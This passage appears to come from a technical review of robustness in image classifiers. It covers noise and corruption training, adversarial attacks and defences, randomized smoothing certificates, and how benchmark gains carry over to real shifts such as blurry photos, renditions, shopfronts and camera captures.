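When Rusak and colleagues trained on noise, they left the noise category out of their ImageNet-C score. A joint experiment could extend this useful precedent to seven families, four of natural corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital) and three of system noise (decoders, resizers and colour formats). To test whether natural corruptions help with resizers, researchers would train three networks for the same number of steps and with the same share of altered pictures. The first would be trained on the other system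 noise (decoders and colour formats), the second on all the natural corruptions, and the third on both. If the third did better on resizers than the first, the natural corruptions would have helped.

A simple score expresses how much protection carries over:

T = [A(family left out) − A(clean)] / [A(family included) − A(clean)]

A is accuracy on the family in question, measured for three networks: one trained on a mixture without that family, one trained on a mixture that includes it, and one trained only on clean pictures. T is the first network's accuracy gain over the clean network divided by the second's. It is 0 if nothing carries over and 1 if the mixture without the family works as well as training on the family itself. For a family that hardly affects the clean network, such as similar decoders, the denominator is close to zero and T means little, so the paper should report the accuracies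 too.

Repeating this for every family takes only 18 mixtures, because some networks can be used in several comparisons. Training three networks on each mixture, to distinguish one-point differences from chance, would require 54 ResNet-50s. Tang and colleagues released more than 100 trained networks, so this is well within reach of a large group. The same 54 networks could also be tested on unseen pooling rules and number formats.

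A test of this question would need to separate system noise from natural corruptions carefully. Rusak and colleagues warn that training and test alterations are hard to separate cleanly, and here the two families overlap because pixelation resembles a crude resizer and JPEG compression involves a decoder. Researchers should report the results with and without such pairs.

Researchers could also test on real devices, as *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) did. It fine-tuned one version of MobileNetV2 with Gaussian noise and another with random changes of hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality, meant to imitate the image processing in different phones. It then measured how often each version's answers differed between photographs from an iPhone and a Samsung phone. Adding a version fine-tuned with a mixture of decoders and resizers would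 show whether simulated system noise helps with the differences users encounter.

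## Does noise training defend against adversarial attacks?

The attacker in the phone app is a fifth-degree test because he computes a pattern tailored to the finished model. Noise training helps only a little against him. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under two very faint attacks by eight and ten points, and ordinary adversarial training did much better. To get a guarantee against small changes, a developer must also add noise when the model is in use and take a vote over many noisy copies of each input. Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy on natural corruptions, depending on the size and type of the attacks used in training.

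### Why the nearest error is so close

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes in random noise can still have a mistake very close to the clean picture. Ford and colleagues explain why in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose the classifier's boundary is a flat plane at distance d from the picture, and every point beyond it is an error. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the picture towards or away from the plane by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. An error occurs when this amount exceeds d. If μ is the error rate in noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z, then

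μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the boundary is about 0.23 away.

The noise is far longer than 0.23, the distance at which there is an error. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the typical length of the noise is σ times the square root of this number, or about 39. Random changes of this length cause an error only once in a hundred tries, even though there is an error about 170 times closer. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values, the typical length is 5.5, or 24 times the distance to the error.

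This is because only one direction leads straight to the plane. Random noise is spread over all 150,528 directions, so nearly all of it is parallel to the plane, while an attacker who knows the gradient can move straight toward it. Better accuracy in noise moves the plane farther away, but very slowly. To increase the distance from 0.23 to 1, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to fall from 1% to below one in 10²³, which no test could measure.

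Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several image classifiers. For each test picture, they found the noise level σ at which the network was wrong 1% of the time and used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the results were close to the formula's prediction for a flat boundary. Both noise training and adversarial training increased the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the tolerated noise and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

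The formula can be badly wrong for a single picture, because the rate of one kind of mistake in noise doesn't rule out a much closer mistake of another kind. With noise of σ = 0.08, one ImageNet classifier mistook a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of tries, so the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is about 0.25 away. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.19. But an attack that accepted any wrong answer found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the panda as an indri, a kind of lemur.

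A second result, from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for error regions of any shape. If μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies of a picture lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit. The limit holds for every classifier, but it applies only to the noisy copies and not to the clean picture. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already near it, so their noisy pictures could be much farther from an error only if the networks made fewer errors in noise.

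Even without an attack, a small change to a noisy image can make a model misclassify it. An InceptionV3 trained on Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise when the noise was added directly to the images. Its accuracy was only 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, which contain the same kind of noise followed by light JPEG compression. It recognised one noisy image of a space shuttle with 99% confidence before compression but classified it as a submarine afterwards.

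### Noise-trained networks under attack

Rusak and colleagues attacked their ResNet-50s with two gradient-based methods, PGD for the L∞ limit and DDN for the L2 limit. Both are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker can see the network's weights and compute its gradients.

| ResNet-50 (accuracy in %) | Clean | L2 attack, 0.12 | L∞ attack, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
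| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 75.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial training | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Each attack followed the gradient of the network it targeted, so it was adapted to that network's defence. The attacks took 200 steps, and increasing the number from 100 to 200 made no significant difference, so more steps of the same kind would probably not have found many more errors. The gain from noise training is therefore likely to be real. Noise training also does not reduce clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training reduces it by almost 15 points.

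But the budgets are tiny. An L∞ limit of 0.001 is a quarter of one brightness level, about a thirtieth of the 8/255 common in research on attacks. Saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit format would undo such a change through rounding. Even so, the noise-trained network kept only 37% of its correct answers under this attack, compared with 24% for the ordinary network and 97% for the adversarially trained one. At the budgets a real attacker would use, the gain from noise training may well disappear. Rusak and colleagues claim little for the gain, since they ran the test only to check that noise training had not made the network easier to attack.

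Random noise is more useful for exposing defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet, such as compressing the input as a JPEG, reducing its number of brightness levels, or resizing it at random. These had seemed to work because they deprived attacks of useful gradients, until other researchers found ways around them. None of them improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. If a defence moves errors further from the original input, accuracy in noise should normally rise too, and measuring that takes far less effort than designing a strong attack.

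An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits is an exception to this test. It resisted small attacks but did no better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to its decision boundary being far from flat. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a network resists attacks, since every noise-trained network passes it.

### Attacks that were not in training

The attacks in the table limit either the change to each pixel or the total length of the change. Real attackers can also warp a picture or cover it with a texture. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks of other kinds. One limits the sum of all pixel changes (L1), one warps the picture, and one alters the wave strengths stored in a JPEG file. The other three add fog, snowflakes or a striped texture called Gabor noise.

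Adversarial fog and snow are much harder than the corruptions of the same name in ImageNet-C. The attack adjusts the fog's pattern over 200 steps, using the gradient of the network under attack to push its prediction towards a randomly chosen wrong class, whereas ImageNet-C draws the fog at random. Optimised snowflakes reduced accuracy more than random ones, even though they were fainter.

A network's score against an attack A is

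UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of its accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training against A)

If networks trained specifically against snow average 60% accuracy over the six sizes and the tested network averages 15%, its score for snow is 25, meaning its accuracy is 25% of theirs. The last column below is the average score over the six attacks.

| Training of ResNet-50 | L1 | Warping | JPEG | Fog | Snow | Gabor | Mean |
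|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1 | 24.9 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| Stylised pictures | 22.8 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 27.4 | 28.2 | 1.8 | 23.9 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 16.2 |
| AugMix | 34.3 | 38.8 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 11.1 | 23.2 |

AugMix gains ten points on average without training on any noise or attack. Part of this gain fits the similarity account, because AugMix shears, rotates and shifts its images, and one of its largest gains is against warping. Patch Gaussian, which pastes patches of noise into images, gains three points. It does slightly worse against snow. It does better against fog, as it did on ImageNet-C in the comparison by Rusak and colleagues. Pretraining on more data, about a billion images, helped less than AugMix did, raising the mean score of ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network, from 13.4 to 19.0.

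Adversarial training still defends far better. Training a ResNet-50 on L2 attacks of length up to 9.4 raised its mean score from 14.0 to 50.7, but lowered clean accuracy from 86.7% to 76.8%. A much weaker version, which changed each pixel value by at most one brightness level, offered a better trade-off. It raised the mean score to 30.7 and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. The comparison with AugMix is rough, because these networks were trained on 100 classes and the AugMix network on all 1,000. It still suggests that weak adversarial training protects better against attackers than AugMix does, with almost the same clean accuracy but more computation.

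Tang and colleagues found that augmentation with AugMix or Mixup lowered robustness to attacks in most cases. Their attacks included PGD, several methods with other limits, and AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The L∞ limits were 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. They measured robustness with their worst-case score, which requires a correct answer under every attack in the set.

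Differences in how results are combined across attacks explain part of the conflict. In the table above, AugMix does no better than ordinary training against the JPEG attack, which almost always succeeds. If a picture had to survive all six attacks, nearly every picture would fail because of the JPEG attack, and AugMix's ten-point advantage would mostly vanish. Worst-case scores can be much lower than scores for a single attack. In results from Tang and colleagues, a WideResNet-101 kept 36.6% of its correct answers under PGD at 0.5/255 but only 9.6% in the worst case.

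This can't be the whole explanation, because AugMix also raised the scores against plain attacks in tests by Kang and colleagues, from 2.7 to 6.1 for L∞ and from 6.6 to 13.4 for L2. But their attacks had to make the model predict one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error at all. AugMix might make that harder still without moving the nearest error further from the original input. For the phone app, the worst-case score matters more, because the attacker can try every method and needs only one to succeed.

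Other results from the same benchmark suggest that a high ImageNet-C score is a poor guide to security. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K and dropout both greatly improved a vision transformer's ImageNet-C score, but pretraining lowered the worst-case score, and dropout slightly reduced robustness to attacks in most cases.

### Voting over noisy copies

Everything so far adds noise during training only. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, also add it when the classifier is in use. Their program makes many copies of the incoming picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs a noise-trained network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the winning class gets a share of at least p₁ of the votes in the long run and no other class gets more than p₂. Then no change to the picture with an L2 length below

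R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the result of the vote. In practice the program sets p₂ to 1 − p₁, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

This is the same formula as for the flat boundary. A network that is wrong in 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 has p₁ = 0.99, so R is again 0.23. For a linear classifier, voting doesn't change the predictions, and the nearest error is exactly R away. A neural network may have errors much closer to the picture than 0.23, but the noisy copies are spread over a wide area, and too few of them land in a small pocket of errors to change the vote.

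The proof asks how badly the network could behave given what is known about it. An attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by that change, δ. His best case is a network whose wrong answers all lie beyond a flat plane at right angles to δ, so that every bit of movement brings more copies across. The winning class then keeps a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ )

and wins as long as this exceeds one half. Take σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.99, which gives R = 0.58. After a change of length 0.5, the original answer still has at least 63% of the votes. After a change of length 0.6, its share could fall to 47%. Every other arrangement of errors is less harmful, so the guarantee needs no assumption about the network's architecture or training. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody could guarantee a larger radius from p₁ and p₂ alone.

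The program can't compute p₁ exactly, so it uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to estimate a conservative lower limit for that class's share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture with a ResNet-50. Even if all 100,000 copies are assigned to the same class, the lower limit is only about 0.99993, so R can't exceed 3.8σ. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close.

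The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that the smoothed classifier got right with a guaranteed radius of at least the given value, using the best σ for each radius.

| σ | Correct without attack (%) | Guaranteed radius (L2) | Correct with guarantee (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 1 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 2 | 19 |
| 1 | 44 | 3 | 12 |

Rusak and colleagues also measured 49% for their noise-trained ResNet-50, under an attack of length 0.12. The smoothed classifier reaches about the same accuracy at four times that length, and against every possible attack instead of one. Its figure comes from 500 pictures, so it could be off by a few points. The smoothed classifier is less accurate than the ResNet-50 on clean pictures, at 67% against 75%. Noise training is necessary here, because without it the network would often misclassify the noisy pictures and the correct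 label would lose the vote. But the guarantee comes from the voting, so a developer who trains on noise and then classifies each picture once has no guarantee.

The guarantee is also narrower than it may seem. Making a whole picture brighter by one level out of 255 is a change of length 1.5, three times the radius in the table's first row. Fog, blur or a different resizer usually changes a picture by much more. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over all pixel values alters each by only a third of a brightness level, whereas an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows changes of length up to 12. The classifier may well cope with many of these larger changes, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Even within the radius, the theorem guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can also make the vote so close that the program abstains, which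 may be enough if abstentions get the picture through.

### From adversarial training to natural corruptions

If errors in noise and adversarial errors are so closely linked, adversarial training ought to help against natural corruptions too. Rusak and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet when they tested published networks. A selection of their results for a ResNet-50:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Adversarial training |
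|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2 | 29.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 |
| Frosted glass | 26.8 | 30.8 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| JPEG compression | 53.4 | 56.3 |

Fog and contrast account for almost half of the total loss. On the other 13 corruptions, average accuracy falls by about six points, from 38.7 to 32.5%, while clean accuracy falls by about 15 points. These 13 corruptions therefore reduce the adversarially trained network's accuracy less than the ordinary network's, but its clean accuracy is much lower to begin with. The pattern is similar for an adversarially trained ResNet-152, whose average accuracy falls from 45 to 35% and whose accuracy on fog falls from 49.1 to 4.6%.

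The losses on Gaussian noise don't contradict the geometry, because the flat-boundary tests used much weaker noise. Their noise caused errors 1% of the time, while the noise in ImageNet-C is so strong that even the ordinary network is wrong 70% of the time. When a network gets more than half of the noisy copies of an image wrong, the isoperimetric inequality no longer links its error rate in noise to the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

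On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved average accuracy on corruptions. It beat noise training on every kind of blur, but noise training was better overall. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on the strongest contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%, and accuracy on fog fell too. Both groups therefore found that adversarial training reduces accuracy on fog and contrast. Their results differ on most other corruptions, where the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet outweighed most of the gains.

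That loss depends on the size of the attacks used in training. Kang and colleagues trained a series of ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes, raising the L∞ limit on the training attacks from one model to the next. They then tested the models on six unseen attacks, which show how far robustness carries over to other kinds of change, although they are not natural corruptions.

| L∞ limit in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against L∞ | Mean score, six unseen attacks |
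|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

As the training perturbation grows beyond about 8/255, the network continues to become more robust to the attack it trains on but loses clean accuracy and robustness to everything else. Siedel and colleagues found a similar effect with strong Gaussian noise. A developer who tests only against the attack used in training would choose 16/255 and miss these losses.

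Half-adversarial training with the stronger recipe made the ViT-B/16 of Tang and colleagues more robust to natural corruptions with almost no loss of clean accuracy, probably also because the attacks were small and the mixture included clean pictures. With the weaker shared recipe, which had left the network poorly trained, even an attack limit of 16/255 did no visible harm. The share of correct answers that stayed correct under every attack of the smallest size rose from 22 to 52%. Convolutional networks trained only on adversarial pictures did worse on ImageNet-C.

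The type of change must matter, because size can't explain why fog and contrast suffer most. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, halving a picture's contrast changes a typical value by about 0.125. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.125 changes the picture by just as much, and both far exceed an attack limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. Yet on CIFAR-10, adversarial training helps against the noise and hurts on low contrast. An attack with a small L∞ limit is a faint pattern, so a network trained against it may also learn to ignore a faint picture, as noise-trained networks seem to. In the ImageNet-UA experiments, the best L2 training also improved robustness to every unseen attack except fog.

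How freely the attacker can shape the perturbation also seems to matter. Ordinary adversarial training lets the attacker draw a separate pattern for each picture, and it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by 10 points. Universal adversarial training uses one pattern for all pictures. With an AlexNet, it raised average accuracy from 21.1% to 22.2%, but the gain came only from the noise corruptions, and accuracy on the others fell slightly. The adversarial noise of Rusak and colleagues allows no patterns, and it raised accuracy by 12 points. The networks and budgets differ, so this ordering is only suggestive.

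Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, give the attacker a different kind of freedom. Their method, AdA, passes each training picture through a second network that normally reproduces it, such as one for sharpening or compressing images. The attacker may not touch the pixels. He changes the second network's weights φ by a small amount δ:

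minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of ℓ(θ; c(x; φ + δ), y) ], with δ at most a fraction ν of the weights in each layer

Here c(x; φ + δ) is the output image. On CIFAR-10, ν was 0.015, so a layer's weights could change by at most 1.5% of their overall size. Changes this small shift colours across the image, and with the compression network they also remove fine detail and leave a grid of artefacts. These effects look much more like natural corruptions than a faint pixel pattern does. The method also measures how similar the output is to the original and weakens any change that goes too far, so that the label still fits.

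Combined with other augmentation methods, AdA reached a mean corruption error of 7.83% on CIFAR-10-C, against 10.90% for AugMix. Perceptual adversarial training, which alters pixels directly but limits the change by how different the picture looks, had an error of 23.51%. DeepAugment, which distorts the same kind of second network at random, reached 8.11%, so searching for the worst distortion may have added little on corruptions. The search appears to help more against adversarial attacks, where Calian and colleagues report significant improvements over both AugMix and DeepAugment for L2 and L∞ limits. The same model can therefore become more robust to both natural corruptions and attacks.

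Their theory also gives conditions under which random distortions of this kind are enough. With unlimited data, an idealised version of DeepAugment learns to classify corrupted pictures without error if the training distortions never change the correct label and cover every corruption that can occur in the test. The second condition is a strict form of the similarity account, and a developer can't check it for corruptions that nobody has thought of.

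## Does it help with shifts in real images that nobody simulated?

Training on noise and corruptions can help when the real shift changes sharpness or texture, as in blurred photographs and paintings, but it hardly helps when the shift changes what is in the scene, such as the look of a country's shopfronts. Most of the gains come from broad augmentations like AugMix, while training on plain noise tends to add a point or two. The two relevant comparisons give conflicting results for pictures taken with a real camera under varied light.

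### Separating robustness from accuracy

A better classifier usually does better on unfamiliar pictures too, even if nobody trained it for robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted pictures beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

ρ = (accuracy on shifted pictures) − β(clean accuracy)

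Taori and colleagues obtain the prediction function, β, by fitting a line through 78 models trained on ImageNet in the usual way. They fit it to the log odds of each model being right, because the points then lie closest to a straight line. They also report relative robustness, τ, which is a model's accuracy on shifted pictures with the intervention minus its accuracy on them without it.

As a made-up example, suppose the line predicts that a shift halves the odds of a correct answer. An ordinary network with 75% clean accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, so its predicted odds under the shift are 1.5 to 1, or 60% accuracy. The table compares it with three alternatives.

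| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Shifted | Predicted | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger network | 80 | 67 | 67 | 0 | +7 |
| Mild noise training | 75 | 63 | 60 | +3 | +3 |
| Strong noise training | 60 | 50 | 43 | +7 | −10 |

Strong noise training has the highest effective robustness but is the worst choice for classifying these pictures, while the larger network is the best choice despite having no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a useful intervention raise both ρ and τ. Effective robustness helps explain why a model improved, but a developer choosing between models should compare their accuracies.

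### Do simulated corruptions predict real shifts?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Seven of their shifts use unmodified images. ImageNetV2 was newly collected using ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. Two more shifts use single video frames, and another two use the same videos but count an answer as correct only if the model also classifies all the similar neighbouring frames (up to 20) correctly. The last, ImageNet-A, contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

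The researchers then asked whether models with high effective robustness on simulated corruptions also had high effective robustness on the real shifts. The table gives correlations across the models that had a robustness intervention or extra training data.

| Real shift | All corruptions | Gaussian noise | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.07 |
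| Single frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Single frames, YTBB | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Neighbouring frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.65 | 0.68 | −0.61 |
| Neighbouring frames, YTBB | 0.52 | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.14 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to simulated shifts is at most a weak predictor of robustness to real ones. That is fair for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but the correlation on the video sets is 0.5 to 0.65, which isn't weak.

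In the neighbouring-frame rows, models that resist noise do well and models that resist low contrast do badly, but adversarially trained networks probably explain much of this correlation. They resist noise but not low contrast, and their effective robustness on the ImageNet-Vid neighbouring frames averaged 6.7 points. Yet, like the strongly trained network in the made-up example, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, by 8.5 points on average. The correlation gives no reason to expect that adding noise to the training data would help on video.

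The same study tests this more directly. ResNet-50s were trained from scratch, some on a single corruption each and one on a mixture of Gaussian noise, low contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression, with a corruption and a severity drawn at random for each picture. The average in the second column covers 20 types of corruption, including those used in training.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) | ρ, ImageNetV2 | ρ, YTBB frames | τ, YTBB frames |
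|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.4 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| JPEG compression | 73.6 | 41.8 | −0.2 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Pixelation | 68.5 | 39.6 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Motion blur | 67.5 | 38.7 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Mixture of four | 72.7 | 51.8 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The mixture raises accuracy on corruptions by almost ten points but barely improves effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Because it also lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points, plain accuracy on ImageNetV2 must have fallen by roughly three points. Training on motion blur or pixelation improves effective robustness slightly more, but lowers clean accuracy by about eight points.

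On single YTBB frames, the mixture-trained network is five percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one. Taori and colleagues leave the reason open. Video frames are usually compressed and often blurred, which might explain why training on JPEG compression helped most. This result is less certain than the others because the YTBB set has only 2,530 pictures, its categories match ImageNet's poorly, and clean accuracy predicts accuracy on it less well than on ImageNetV2.

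Noise training was unlikely to help on ImageNetV2, because its pictures were not selected to be noisier or blurrier than ImageNet's. According to a later analysis, much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 comes from statistical bias in how its makers selected the pictures. Correcting for this bias reduces the drop from 11–14 points to 3.6.

### Blurry photographs, paintings, shopfronts and clothes

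Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed an early version of these conclusions and built four test sets to check them. The first is ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions. The second contains 1,000 photographs selected from Flickr searches for ImageNet objects with the word "blurry". The third uses shopfronts from Google Street View, which a model must sort into 20 types of business. The training pictures were taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system, and each test changes the year, the camera or the country. The fourth shows clothes and varies their size, the viewpoint, the zoom and how much of each item is hidden.

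The table gives the change in points from an ordinary ResNet-50, so a positive number is an improvement. The measure is mean average precision for clothes and accuracy for the rest.

| Training | Simulated blur | Real blur | Renditions | Shops, old camera | Shops, France | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | +3 | +1.8 | +1.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Stylised pictures | +4 | +2.0 | +5.4 | −2.7 | −2.6 | +2.0 |
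| AugMix | +11 | +4.3 | +5.0 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| DeepAugment | +10 | +4.5 | +6.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 | +1.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | +20 | +7.0 | +10.7 | – | – | – |

Every method in the table improves accuracy on real blur, and the ranking is close to the one on ImageNet-C's simulated blur, but the gains are smaller. The strongest combination improves accuracy by 20 points on simulated blur and seven on real blur, and AugMix and DeepAugment each lose more than half of their gain. Photographs labelled "blurry" also differ from ImageNet in other ways, such as lighting and composition. With 1,000 pictures, the 1.8-point gain from speckle noise could be chance.

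Renditions have unfamiliar textures, and the methods that disturb texture do best on them. Speckle noise changes texture only slightly and gains little, as did the interleaved noise of Wiemann and colleagues on the same set. Using a larger network, ResNet-152, with no special augmentation gained 5.2 points, about as much as AugMix gained on ResNet-50. Adversarial training made ResNet-50 worse by 4.7 points on renditions and by almost 13 points on real blur.

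Augmentation did little against the shifts in photos of shopfronts and clothes. Whatever the training, error on French shopfronts is twice as high as on North American ones, because the buildings look different and blur or speckle can't imitate that difference. Changing the camera raises the ordinary network's error by only 1.4 points, which left little to recover. Training on speckle noise cut that increase to 1.0 points but raised error with both cameras. On clothes, nearly all the improvement reflects a classifier that is better in general. AugMix, for example, gained 2.2 points on the shifted pictures and 2.8 on the unshifted ones.

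As with simulated corruptions, the training alterations help more when they resemble the real shift. Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong because two of their four test sets show no such benefit.

The two groups also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own comparison. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, so better clean accuracy can't explain its gain. DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The correlation between robustness to simulated corruptions and robustness to ImageNet-R's renditions was only 0.35 across all models, but 0.76 among models with an intervention other than adversarial training. Whether robustness to simulated corruptions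 predicts robustness to real shifts evidently depends on the shift and the models being compared.

### Real cameras

None of these sets isolates what a camera does to a picture. In the phone app, a cheap camera in poor light has to amplify a weak signal or keep its shutter open longer, which produces grain or motion blur. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, reproduced such effects physically. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with the ceiling lamps on or off. They varied the sensor's sensitivity to light (ISO), the shutter speed and the aperture. The dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 pictures.

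They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the original ImageNet images from one half of the collection and tested it on captures of the other half. In two of the runs shown here, real captures replaced half of the fine-tuning images.

| Fine-tuning (accuracy in %) | Clean | ImageNet-C | Real camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
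| Half real captures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half real captures and all augmentations | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Training with AugMix and DeepAugment adds about six points of accuracy on ImageNet-C but none on real-camera pictures. Training on real captures adds 6.2 points on real-camera pictures but less than one on ImageNet-C. Among the three versions trained without real captures, the one with the highest ImageNet-C score has the lowest accuracy on real photographs. Baek and colleagues recommend combining real captures with the digital augmentations, but in their results, adding the augmentations to the captures lowers accuracy by two points on both clean and real-camera pictures.

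The test is easier for a network trained on the captures than for one trained on the augmentations. The captures were taken in the same dark room and from the same screen as the test pictures, with different camera settings, so this is closer to a first-degree test than a fourth-degree one. The result shows that training on the right shift works, but not whether the network would work with another camera.

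Baek and colleagues also tested published models without training them further, and this comparison suggests the opposite. The "average" column covers the 27 manual camera settings under both kinds of light.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Auto exposure | Average setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
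| OpenCLIP, base size | 94.3 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 92.7 |
| DINOv2, base size | 93.6 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 92.2 |

Here the augmented ResNet-50 is 11 points more accurate than the ordinary one across the manual settings and 21 points more accurate with auto exposure. Baek and colleagues list the augmented model as also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which would make it impossible to tell how much the augmentation contributed. But they took the model from Hendrycks and colleagues, who report one model with the pretraining and another with the augmentation, so the label may be a mistake.

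If the conflict is real, the most likely reason is the amount of training, though these two tables alone aren't enough to tell. The augmented model learned from more than a million altered images over a full training run. The fine-tuned networks trained on variations of only about a thousand images, which may be enough to learn the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C but too little to change how they handle light and exposure.

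The last column shows what a developer might gain by changing the camera settings instead of the model. With the best setting for each lighting condition, an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 80.1%, while the largest OpenCLIP model averages 77.6% across settings. The 80.1% is an upper limit, because Baek and colleagues chose the best settings by their accuracy on the test pictures. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) takes up the idea and notes that earlier attempts relied on simulated sensors, which generalised poorly to real shifts.

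Photographing a luminous screen is also unusual. A successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a paper on adapting camera sensors for vision-language models, describes this setup as more realistic.

### Simulated corruptions as a test

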